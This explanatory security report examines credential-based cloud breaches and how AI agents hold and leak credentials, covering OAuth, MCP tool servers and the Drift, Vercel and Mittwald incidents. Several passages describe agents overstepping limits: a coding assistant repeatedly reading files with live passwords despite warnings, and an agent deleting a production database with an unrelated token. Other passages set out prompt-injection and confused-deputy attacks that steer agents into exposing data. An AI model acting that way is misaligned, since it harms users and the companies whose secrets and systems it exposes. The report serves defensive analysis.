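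Prince and colleagues found no evidence that the attacker reached customer data or the global network, and they credit access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys. But because Cloudflare had failed to replace four credentials, responding to the breach was its highest priority for over a month. The company replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems and restarted every machine in its global network. It also sent equipment from an unopened data centre in São Paulo back to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong.

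### Old passwords at Snowflake's customers

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies in the cloud. In 2024, attackers used stolen passwords to log in to many of its customers' accounts and copy the data. Mandiant, which investigated, found that most of the passwords came from infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved logins from infected computers. SecurityWeek reports that some infections dated back to 2020, and some were on contractors' machines also used for personal activities.

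Mandiant found that the affected customers had not changed their passwords, turned on MFA or used network allow lists, which accept logins only from approved locations (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Changing the passwords would have made the stolen ones useless, and MFA or an allow list would probably have stopped most of these logins even if the attackers had the right password. Mandiant saw nothing especially new or sophisticated in the attackers' methods.

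In principle, the customers also had reason to suspect trouble. At least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had prior credential exposure, according to Mandiant's analysis with Snowflake, quoted by TechTarget. Some passwords had gone unchanged for up to four years. But an infected contractor's laptop was outside the customer's systems, and Snowflake had left MFA up to each customer. The contractor, the customer and Snowflake could each have reduced the risk, but none of them was required to.

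The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* reports more than 165 victim organisations and billions of stolen customer records in the Snowflake breaches. The records included the call and text histories of more than 100 million AT&T customers (Krebs on Security, 2026). Santander and Ticketmaster were also victims, and the attackers collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms, according to Cyber Daily's *Canadian man pleads guilty to more than 160 Snowflake-related data breaches* (2026). The Canadian hacker, Connor Moucka, pleaded guilty in August 2026. The following month, a US soldier received a 70-month sentence for crimes that included stealing the AT&T records (Krebs on Security, 2026).

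Snowflake responded with a plan to require customers to use MFA or network restrictions, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 14% of organisations had a Snowflake administrator account with MFA turned off, compared with 37% for cloud services that rent out computing infrastructure. Verizon suspects that customers learned from the breach, but it gives no figure from before 2024, so the gap may already have existed.

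### A firewall's permissions at Capital One

In March 2019, former Amazon engineer Paige Thompson copied data on about 106 million people from the American bank Capital One. The bank kept the data in Amazon's cloud, where it had also set up a web application firewall, a program that inspects incoming web traffic and blocks attacks.

Amazon's cloud includes a metadata service, which gives software on a rented server information about that server, including temporary credentials. Outsiders cannot contact the service directly. But Capital One had misconfigured its firewall, so Thompson could use server-side request forgery to make the firewall send a request to the metadata service and return the answer to her. The firewall acted as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

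The answer contained credentials for the firewall's role, which is the set of permissions that Amazon's cloud gives to a piece of software. The FBI's criminal complaint of July 2019 describes three commands, which obtained the credentials, listed the bank's storage folders and copied their contents. Thompson's file listed more than 700 folders. The firewall didn't need to read credit-card applications to do its job, and according to the complaint, its role did not normally list the folders. Capital One's logs recorded the unusual command, but the bank learned of the theft only in July, when an outsider e-mailed a tip.

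The stolen data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and 1 million Canadian social insurance numbers. Capital One had encrypted its data but acknowledged that the intruder's access also allowed decryption.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's regulator, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020. It found that the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud, and that its internal audit had missed numerous weaknesses there. Capital One corrected the firewall's settings. In November 2019, Amazon introduced a new version of the metadata service that requires a session token, which a simple forged request usually can't obtain. Customers could still use the old version, so the new one protected only those who turned the old one off.

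### What the four breaches have in common

All four attackers used valid credentials, and most had more access than they should have needed for the task.

| Victim | Valid credential | What nobody was minding | Access wider than the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Guessed password | Old test account and application | A test application could open up corporate mailboxes |
| Cloudflare | Stolen token and service accounts | Credentials thought to be unused | A planning application had administrator rights in the bug tracker |
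| Snowflake customers | Stolen passwords | Passwords exposed years earlier | Not established |
| Capital One | Temporary credentials issued to the firewall | The firewall's settings and permissions | A firewall could read card applications |

The attacks were hard to notice because the attackers used valid credentials, so their logins and file copies came from identities that had permission. A company could detect the intrusion only by knowing what those identities usually did, and nobody was monitoring them closely.

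Microsoft's test tenant and Cloudflare's four credentials were forgotten. But Snowflake's customers used their databases all the time, and Capital One's firewall was in service. Those owners had neglected one property of a system they knew about, such as the age of a password or the breadth of a role. A simple inventory would have listed the firewall without showing how broad its role was. Similarly, a company may know that its support agent holds a mail token but not that the token can open every mailbox.

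The damage seems to depend more on how much the attacker could access than on how they got in. At Cloudflare, one of the four missed credentials gave the attacker nothing useful because it led to an isolated environment. Microsoft's test account would probably have been just as harmless if the test application had been isolated from the corporate environment.

### Checking the pattern against 22,000 breaches

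Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, with data from almost a hundred organisations. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely obtained data, so failed attacks are excluded.

Three of the four cases began with a stolen or guessed credential, but credential abuse was the first way in for only 13% of breaches, down from 22% a year earlier. Software flaws were the first way in for 31%, up from 20%. These percentages exclude breaches that began with an employee's mistake or misuse of access.

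Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change in counting. Verizon began to track pretexting as a separate first step. In pretexting, an attacker uses an invented story to get someone's help, for example by phoning an IT help desk and posing as an employee who needs a new password. Such breaches often involve credential abuse too. Verizon calculates that credential abuse would have started 16% of breaches without the change, so the change explains three percentage points of the nine-point fall. The rest may be a real decline, but Verizon also added contributors and collected more bulk data from large extortion and espionage campaigns. One software flaw can expose hundreds of victims in such a campaign, so this data probably raises the share of breaches that begin with software flaws.

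Credential abuse appeared at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with it. In many breaches, then, attackers got in another way and used credentials later. Capital One's attacker, for example, got through the misconfigured firewall before using stolen credentials. Because credentials are so often used after entry, Verizon still treats them as an important place to stop attackers.

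Third parties, such as suppliers of software or cloud services, were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30%. Verizon's definition includes attacks on flaws in a supplier's product, so the 48% probably includes many of the breaches in the 31%, and the two figures can't be added together. This broad definition also makes the 48% weaker evidence about stolen credentials than its apparent match with the Snowflake and Cloudflare cases suggests.

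Verizon traces many of the publicised third-party cloud breaches of 2025 to missing MFA, credentials that nobody had replaced properly, or people and service accounts with more access than they needed. In another dataset, suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud environments, and about one month to fix half of the cases of missing or faulty MFA.

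Part of the delay may come from how hard it is to decide which permissions are excessive. A missing second login factor is easy to recognise, but cloud services offer so many permissions that administrators seldom have time to work out which ones a program needs. Excessive permissions can have serious consequences. In 16% of organisations that had mapped their internal permissions, an intruder with an ordinary account had roughly an 80% or better chance of taking over a key administrator account or system.

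Counts that cover only the cloud are closer to the four cases. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise underpinned 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025. For the first half, *Cloud Threat Horizons* attributed 47.1% of cloud incidents to weak or missing credentials and 29.4% to misconfiguration. These figures are much higher than Verizon's 13%, but "underpinned" is broader than "began with", and Verizon counted breaches of all kinds. Google also has a commercial interest in showing that intruders get in through customers' mistakes rather than through its own infrastructure. The safest conclusion is that stolen credentials matter more in cloud systems than as the first step in breaches generally.

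### Known flaws that stayed open

Many exploited flaws are very well documented, so the 31% is evidence against the idea that attackers choose the least documented control. Over the past year, Verizon could detect attacks on 991 entries in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, and attackers targeted nearly half of these almost every day. About 80% of these frequent targets had entered the public register of software flaws before 2024, so organisations had typically had about two years to fix them.

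Owners sometimes knew about the flaws in their systems. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws detected in their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Scanners had already found the flaws counted in both figures, so a lack of documentation or testing can't explain the delay.

A better explanation is that the organisations had too much to fix. The median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. In one large dataset, the number of detected instances rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, although the number of organisations hardly changed. Whatever the year or the maturity of the organisation, 60% to 70% of instances were still open after a week. Verizon suggests this may be close to a natural limit on how fast organisations can fix flaws.

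A system can be neglected even when its owner knows about a flaw, has a scanner that reports it and employs someone to fix it, if the flaw stays open long enough for an attacker to use it. Public documentation may make the attack easier, because the attacker can copy a method that already works. The React2Keys campaign, for example, attacked a flaw listed almost a year earlier. Attackers seem to prefer well-known methods and poorly maintained targets.

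Attackers who use AI also appear to rely mostly on known techniques. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 people or groups that had used Anthropic's Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical technique they asked about already appeared in 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. But the study could only sort requests into an existing catalogue of techniques, so it would have missed any completely new ones.

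Some exploited flaws were known only to the attackers. Verizon cites an analysis that found attackers had exploited 29% of the flaws in the government catalogue before they were publicly disclosed. In summer 2025, a ransomware gang used one such flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of business programs, to compromise more than 100 organisations. Faster patching could not have prevented the first of those attacks, although tighter network limits might have reduced the damage. Verizon does not divide the 31% into old and new flaws, so readers cannot tell from that figure how many of these breaches came from neglect.

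### The SolarWinds exception

The SolarWinds breach of 2020 is harder to explain as an attack on a neglected control. SolarWinds made Orion, a program that many governments and large companies used to monitor their networks. Attackers got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and inserted a hidden back door, which SolarWinds then sent to customers in ordinary updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The attackers then broke into a much smaller group, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

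For customers, the update process was a very mature control. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. Customers who installed updates promptly, as security guidance recommends, were more exposed than those who delayed.

The weakest-link idea is testable only if it specifies whose controls the attacker was comparing. A defender of the idea could say the weak control was SolarWinds' build system, where the attackers went unnoticed for months, and that may be true. But if an investigator can keep moving up the supply chain until they find a poorly watched control, no breach could ever count against the idea.

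The US government attributed both the SolarWinds attack and Midnight Blizzard's intrusion at Microsoft to the SVR. The same attacker was therefore able to secretly corrupt a trusted supplier's software, and later chose to guess the password of a test account. Effort relative to gain might explain both choices, though effort alone doesn't. The SolarWinds operation was slow and difficult, but it opened thousands of networks at once, so it took little effort per potential victim.

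### Cases chosen after the fact

The four cases are well known partly because they make good stories. A large company losing its executives' e-mail through a test account is more memorable than one losing it through an unavoidable flaw. Microsoft and Cloudflare also wrote their own incident reports, and victims have reasons to emphasise the attacker's skill. Cloudflare's report calls its intruder "sophisticated", even though the intruder got in with stolen credentials that still worked.

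Hindsight adds a further bias. After a breach, investigators examine the attacker's route closely and usually find something that someone should have done better. They rarely look as closely at controls that nobody attacked, many of which might be just as badly neglected.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of breaches begin at a neglected control. If half of all controls are neglected, a neglected control is four times as likely as a well-kept one to be where a breach starts. If 80% of all controls are neglected, the two are equally likely. Verizon's figures on unfixed flaws and missing MFA suggest that neglect is common, but they don't show what share of all controls is neglected.

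The same problem affects evidence that stolen passwords lead to ransomware. Verizon looked for earlier credential leaks from ransomware victims and found none within the year for 27% of them. Half of the others had suffered a leak in the 95 days before the attack became public. We can't tell from this how much a leak raises the risk, because credentials also leak from many organisations that never suffer a ransomware attack, and we have no comparable figure for them.

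Verizon's data isn't limited to a few famous cases, but it has its own selection bias. In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue points out that a breach appears in the data only if the attack succeeded and someone detected and reported it. The data therefore omits attacks that good controls stopped and breaches that nobody noticed. The missing breaches could bias the data in either direction. Victims are less likely to notice an attacker who enters through an unmonitored control, so the data may understate how often breaches begin at such controls.

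Comparing several controls at one victim avoids some of these problems, and Cloudflare's account lets us do this roughly. An attacker with one set of stolen credentials failed to get into the company's Okta login, its dashboard and a server in São Paulo, but got into its wiki and bug tracker because the credentials for them still worked. This supports the idea that attackers reach neglected controls by trying what they have, without needing to know in advance which controls are weak. But this is only one case, and the stolen credentials limited which systems the attacker had reason to try.

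## The credentials an agent holds and whose authority it uses

The intruder at Cloudflare got in with credentials that had been issued to software and that the company had failed to replace. Every agent adds more software-held credentials, because it needs proof of permission to do anything in another system. How the agent got a credential largely determines what a thief can do with it.

### Keys, service accounts and grants

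An agent usually gets access through a fixed key, a shared service account or an OAuth grant from a user. A fixed key, often called an API key, is a long string that a service issues once and accepts until someone cancels it. A developer at the support company could paste a key for the customer database into a tool server's settings in a minute. The database would then accept any request with that key, and its log would show the key but not the person behind the request.

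A shared service account is a non-human identity that several programs use. The company can change its permissions in one place and switch it off. But the account needs enough access for the program that requires the most, so the other programs get more than they need. If the support agent shares an account with the program that produces the monthly sales report, the agent can read all the data the report requires.

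An OAuth grant gives one application part of a user's access without revealing the user's password. It names the application and lists what it may do, so it is easier to limit than an API key. But an employee can easily create one without telling anyone. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes personal agents that reach work applications through OAuth grants, passwords and API keys but stay outside the consoles where companies manage agents. Markovic's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports that agents built inside sales databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials too.

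### The OAuth exchange

Suppose the administrator wants the support agent to send mail from the support mailbox. The console sends the administrator's browser to the mail provider's login page, so the agent system never receives the password. The provider then shows a consent page listing the scopes, the named permissions the application is requesting, such as "send mail" or "read all mail".

If the administrator agrees, the provider sends the browser back to the agent system with an authorisation code, which the agent system exchanges for two tokens. It sends the access token with every request to the mailbox. This token often expires after about an hour, so the agent system uses the refresh token, which may work for months, to get new access tokens without asking the administrator again.

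A token can also name its audience, the service that should accept it. Suppose the support company's login system issues tokens for both the customer database and the payroll system. If payroll doesn't check the audience, anyone who obtains a database token may be able to use it to access payroll. The MCP standard therefore requires tool servers to accept only tokens issued for them.

| What an attacker has | What it allows | What limits it |
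|---|---|---|
| The user's consent to a malicious application | Everything in the scopes, with no theft needed | A company rule on which applications and scopes employees may approve |
| Authorisation code | One attempt to get tokens, usually within minutes | A secret or one-time value that only the real application holds |
| Access token | Everything in its scopes, from any computer, until it expires | Narrow scopes, a short life, an audience check |
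| Refresh token | New access tokens until it expires or someone revokes it | Revocation, or replacing the token at each use so that a second use of the old one raises an alarm |

Multifactor authentication was missing at Microsoft and at Snowflake's customers, but it does not stop a thief who already has a token, because the user has already logged in. A provider can tie a token to a cryptographic key held by the application, so that the token alone is useless. It can also require the application's secret before accepting a refresh token. But a thief who breaks into the application's servers may find the tokens, the key and the secret together.

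### The confused deputy

A credential can also cause harm without being leaked or stolen. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no permission to change that file told the compiler to save output under its name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in an agent that holds broad authority and accepts instructions from an untrusted source.

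If a support agent's database account can read every customer's record, a stranger without database access can submit a ticket asking for the delivery address on someone else's order, and the agent can look it up and send it to them. *AI Workflow Flaw Could Let Attackers Access Sensitive Data by Simply Asking* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the research group Noma Labs found a flaw of this type, which the group calls Workflow Identity Hijacking. It lets attackers use a workflow's privileged access to internal data without prompt injection, so a filter that looks for injected instructions may miss the attack.

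The usual fix is for the agent to use the authority of whoever it is working for. When an employee asks for a record, the agent presents a token with that employee's permissions, and the database refuses access to any record the employee could not open. When a customer asks, the harness limits the lookup to that customer's record.

An employee's authority is still much broader than any one task. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) discusses agents that run jobs on shared supercomputers under a researcher's account. In one example, a researcher who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. Hostile text in the job's log leads the agent to read project B's files. The researcher is allowed to read those files, so the system records only permitted activity. Li calls this a "hijacked authorized agent". This is a position paper with no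 measurements, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed.

The two problems can be put together using sets. Let U be everything the user may do, A everything the agent may do and T everything the task requires. An action should go ahead only if it belongs to all three:

permitted = U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose an employee is allowed to open 40,000 customer records, and the agent is allowed to look up records and send mail. The ticket concerns one customer, so T contains one record. The system enforces only A if the agent uses its own account, and only U if it uses the employee's grant alone. Ordinary identity systems don't record T, and enforcing T would have stopped the agent in Li's example.

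### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, which makes sales software, acquired it in 2024. To be useful, the chatbot needs to connect to a company's other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Drift therefore held OAuth tokens for many companies.

According to Salesloft's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an attacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes that Salesloft did not say at the time how the attacker had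 entered the GitHub account.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce systems from 8 to 18 August, first counting the records and then exporting them in bulk. The attacker searched the exported data for more credentials, including Amazon keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

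Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, learned of the breach on 23 August. It found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen support data and replaced them, though it saw no suspicious use of them. Customers send keys to support staff when they want help, so old tickets like those the support company's agent reads can contain many credentials.

The attacker used each token at the service it was meant for, so an audience check would have passed. Drift's customers had not lost a password, Salesforce had no flaw to fix, and nothing in these accounts involves the chatbot's language model.

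The breadth of the access did matter. The attacker also took tokens for Drift's e-mail feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google says these tokens could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift, and no others at the same company. A rule accepting Drift's token only from Drift's usual internet addresses might also have helped. Of the 20 addresses Larsen and colleagues list for the attacker, 18 belong to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The rule would have refused requests from these addresses, although an attacker inside Drift's cloud environment might have been able to send them from Drift's own.

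### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. Its breach began at Context.ai, a small AI company. In June 2025, Context.ai released a consumer "AI Office Suite" whose agents could make presentations and documents and act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but Context.ai (2026) says in *Security Update* that at least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. It adds that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed an employee to grant such broad permissions.

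In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, notified one customer, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. It learned only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down a product's servers does not by itself cancel its tokens, because the service that issued them still has a record of each user's consent. Neither company says whether the attacker used the Vercel employee's token before or after the shutdown.

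According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a hosted program reads when it runs. Many hold database passwords or API keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read its value back later, and the attacker read variables that lacked this mark.

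Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It told customers to replace every secret they had not marked as sensitive, and warned that deleting a project was not enough because the stolen secrets might still give access to other systems. It has since announced stronger defaults for the variables that hold these secrets. Vercel confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and others that the attacker had not altered the software packages Vercel publishes. It closed the incident on 16 October.

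Vercel and Context.ai each give more detail about the other company's part in the incident than about their own. Vercel's bulletin does not mention the "Allow All" grant or the settings that permitted it, and Context.ai does not explain how the intruder entered its cloud environment. Vercel also does not explain how a token for an office tool led to control of the whole Google account.

Neither company says when its intrusion began. The security company Trend Micro dated the start to around June 2024, a year before Context.ai released the office suite. If that date is right, the Vercel employee's token cannot have been part of the attack from the beginning.

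The employee's consent affected customers who had probably never heard of Context.ai. Several ordinary controls could have broken this chain. Vercel could have blocked broad grants to unapproved applications, Context.ai could have revoked all its users' tokens in March, and customers could have marked their secrets as sensitive.

### How secrets reach the model

Drift's and Context.ai's tokens leaked from servers. Agents also create a newer kind of leak, in which a secret enters the text the model reads. Kenney and colleagues point out that such a secret can then be copied into conversation histories, logs, stored memory, generated code and error messages. Deleting the original message does little good once those copies exist.

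Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported a case in November 2026 in which a coding assistant exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system by repeatedly reading entire configuration files over 10 sessions. During a routine code review, it failed to find its configuration file and collected all the computer's variables instead. The assistant probably needed only one or two settings, but the files also contained live passwords. Warnings in earlier sessions did not stop it, which is a reason to have the harness block access to such files rather than rely on instructions. One reported case cannot show how common this behaviour is.

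In *Phishing the agent*, the login company Okta describes a test in which it built a website for a fictitious pie business and asked an agent to fill in the inquiry form. The agent put all its stored passwords, API keys and access tokens into the e-mail field. The model was a small one that its makers had deliberately left without safety restrictions, so the test is weak evidence of how leading models behave. But it does show that an agent can leak secrets it has access to without an attacker asking for them.

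The largest study concerns skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills, 10% of those on a public marketplace. A search of the text and code left 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, three times with an ordinary request and three times with hostile text in the material the skill was reading. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

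Of the skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) had confirmed leaks. Of these, 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 were malicious. The 437 skills had 1,371 separate problems, of which 1,007 involved exposed output, mostly debugging messages. Developers often print a token while testing to check that it works. In an ordinary program that message may go no further, but a harness passes a tool's printed output to the model, and an attacker can then request the token through a later prompt injection. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token.

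In Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the 520 skills, 283 leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs, and the other 237 met the test for a leak only when the researchers added hostile text. Their statement that 466 skills leaked during normal execution is hard to reconcile with these counts, so 283 is a safer figure for everyday leakage. The study counts published skills, not installed ones, so the share of users affected could be higher or lower than 3.1%.

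Credentials also leak through files that developers publish by accident. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs most commands. If the user chooses not to be asked again, it can save the approved command word for word, including any password in it. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file that holds these approvals, 1,122 of which contained at least one secret. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

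Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, although one company confirmed that its key had been live. The security company GitGuardian checked the 24,008 secrets it found in public configuration files for MCP tool servers and verified 2,117 (about 9%) as valid. A count of exposed secrets can therefore greatly overstate the number an attacker could use.

Companies may miss these leaks if they search only a project's usual documentation. Radware's *The New .env* found that in two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential through an agent's instruction file, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. Removing a credential from a file leaves it in any copies of the project, and only cancelling it makes every copy useless. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which they had written a credential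 into a skill, but more than 50 independent copies of such projects still contained the old credentials.

The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that code changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets at about twice the rate of those made by people alone. The assistants may not have caused the difference, since people who use them may start more new projects or have less experience with keys.

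### A test of keeping secrets behind a vault

A vault is a separate program that stores credentials and adds them to requests after they leave the agent. The support agent would send a request that names "the mail connection", and the vault would add the token before the request reached the mail provider. The token would never be in the model's input, so the model could not repeat it.

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a vault made by their own employer, Corvic AI. They ran programs in the environment where the agent's code executes and made 16 checks using two connections, one to GitHub and one to an economic data service. They looked for credentials in the environment's variables and in 12 places where credentials are commonly stored. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach a credential to a request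 going to the wrong destination.

All 16 checks gave the result the researchers wanted. The vault logged in to GitHub, and they found no credential anywhere else. The environment also could not reach the cloud metadata services, the kind of service Capital One's attacker used to get the firewall's credentials. The economic-data connection leaked nothing but did not work, because someone had configured the vault to put the key in the wrong part of the request.

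This is a useful check of one product's basic operation, but it cannot provide a failure rate because the vendor's own staff chose a small number of checks. They did not test a destination that an attacker had taken over, or a website that redirects the request elsewhere. They also did not run prompt-injection attacks on an agent using the vault, which they say would be the most valuable next step.

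Their estimates of the remaining risk better show the limits of a vault. On a scale up to 25, they lowered the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too much access only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because a token that can delete a database can still do so when a vault supplies it.

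### What the remedies stop

Short-lived tokens reduce the time a thief has, but only if every credential that can renew them is equally hard to steal or use. Drift's attacker held refresh tokens, so limiting access tokens to one hour would have changed little. A safer design gives the agent an access token for one task and no refresh token. Even then, an automated attacker could copy a large database in an hour, and an agent that runs overnight needs some lasting identity to request its next token.

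Narrow scopes limit the damage a token can do while it is valid. In an incident that daily.dev summarises from GitGuardian, an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds with an API token that was unrelated to its task and had far too much access. No attacker was involved. A read-only token would have prevented the deletion. But a company can choose only from the scopes a service offers. For example, a mail provider may offer permission to send mail but no way to limit it to the customer who wrote the ticket.

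Giving each agent its own identity lets the company see what the agent did and shut it off without locking out an employee. If the agent logs in as the employee, the company can't tell from the records which of them acted. But a separate identity with broad permissions of its own brings back the confused deputy problem. Some login systems can issue a token that names both the user and the agent, so that a service can check the permissions of both. This check becomes harder when one agent passes work to another.

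Keeping secrets outside the model prevents the leaks that Chen and colleagues found in debugging output, as long as the tool's code never receives the secrets either. It would not have stopped the two breaches, because the attackers took tokens from the companies' cloud environments. Like Drift, a vault stores many credentials in one place, and a flawed tool server can expose any token that passes through it. The vault therefore needs at least as much protection as the most valuable system its credentials give access to.

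With all four remedies in place, the support agent might hold a one-hour token, issued in its own name, that only lets it reply to one customer. A malicious ticket could still cause it to promise that customer a refund the company doesn't owe. Kenney and colleagues recommend that ordinary code check each action outside the model, and that a person approve transfers, deletions and other high-stakes actions. The code can enforce the task's limits only if someone has defined the task precisely enough. An employee who tells the agent to "sort out this customer's problem" has not said whether that includes a refund, and Li lists how users should specify the limits of open-ended work as an open question.

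## Tool servers: flawed, exposed and malicious

Even a one-hour token for a single task has to pass through a tool server, and whoever controls that server can use the token. An attacker can exploit a bug in a tool server, find a server that its owner left open to the internet, or publish a malicious server and wait for somebody to install it.

### What a tool server receives and returns

The harness connects to tool servers through a component called the MCP client. The client first requests the name, description and required input format of each tool on a server. It then passes the model's tool calls to the server, which checks the values, contacts the database and returns the result.

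Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires servers to validate every input, control access, limit how often clients call them and clean their output. Most of the client's duties are only recommended. It "should" show the user the input values before sending them and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. A harness can therefore follow the protocol without ever consulting the user.

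A server may also change its list of tools after an administrator has approved it. It should notify clients that subscribe to such changes, but a malicious server can withhold the notice.

### How the protocol divides authentication

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules for servers that clients reach over the web, while a server on the user's computer should take its credentials from that computer's environment.

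A protected web server uses the OAuth exchange with one extra step at the start. The client sends a request without a token, and the server rejects it and identifies the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The client then obtains a token whose audience is the tool server and attaches it to every later request.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the tool server to forward the client's token to the mail provider behind it. The server must instead use a separate token that the provider issued. Forwarding the client's token could cause the provider's logs to attribute requests to the wrong party, and could let someone with a stolen token use the tool server as a relay to the provider.

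| Party | What it must do | What the protocol leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Client in the harness | Name the intended tool server when requesting a token | Whether a person approves each call |
| Tool server | Accept only tokens issued for it, and store tokens securely | Whether to require a login at all, and how much access to hold at the service behind it |
| Authorisation server | Follow OAuth's security rules | How long access tokens last, although they should be short-lived |
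| Service behind the tool server | Nothing, because the protocol doesn't cover it | Which permissions it offers |

The second token also makes a confused deputy attack possible when one tool server acts for many clients. The mail provider may treat the tool server as a single application and set a browser cookie after the user first consents, so that it doesn't ask again. An attacker can then register a client with the tool server and send the user a link that starts a new login. The provider finds the cookie and skips its consent page, and the tool server sends the resulting authorisation code to the attacker. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires such a server to get the user's consent for each new client before contacting the provider.

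The July 2026 revision of the protocol gave developers more of this work. It removed sessions, which had let a server recognise a client across requests but which an attacker could hijack. A server that needs to remember something, such as a half-finished order, now issues a reference string that the client sends back with the next call. The server must not treat the string as proof of identity, because an attacker may guess or steal it.

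Akamai, an internet security company, says the revision removes session hijacking and weak login methods, but expects attackers to abuse the information that each application must now manage itself. The Agentic AI Foundation says clients must now also check which authorisation server sent a login response if the response names one. This helps against an attacker who runs one authorisation server and tries to collect codes issued by another.

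Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) reports that the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited gained its first MCP entry on 2 September 2026. The flaw was in LiteLLM, a program that companies use to route requests to different AI models. Its login check sometimes gave a request an empty identity and let it continue instead of refusing it.

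### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald is a German web host whose customers are mainly agencies that build websites. It ran an MCP server so that customers could connect AI assistants to mStudio, its control panel. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) retraces the break-in from the company's timeline.

An attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server on 21 October 2026. Web hosts were busy that evening with PHP2Shell, a group of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. *PHP2Shell* (Burkardt, 2026) reports that the Swiss host cyon took more than 100,000 websites offline that day because of the PHP flaws. The attacker may have chosen that evening because web hosts were busy, but nobody has shown this.

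From 23 October, the attacker used the platform as an ordinary customer would, registering test accounts and using extensions, but also tried simple injection attacks. On 27 October, the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw in the MCP server five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour in one of its systems on 4 November, eight days after the break-in and two weeks after the first test. It locked the attacker's first account, identified the MCP server as the way in and switched it off.

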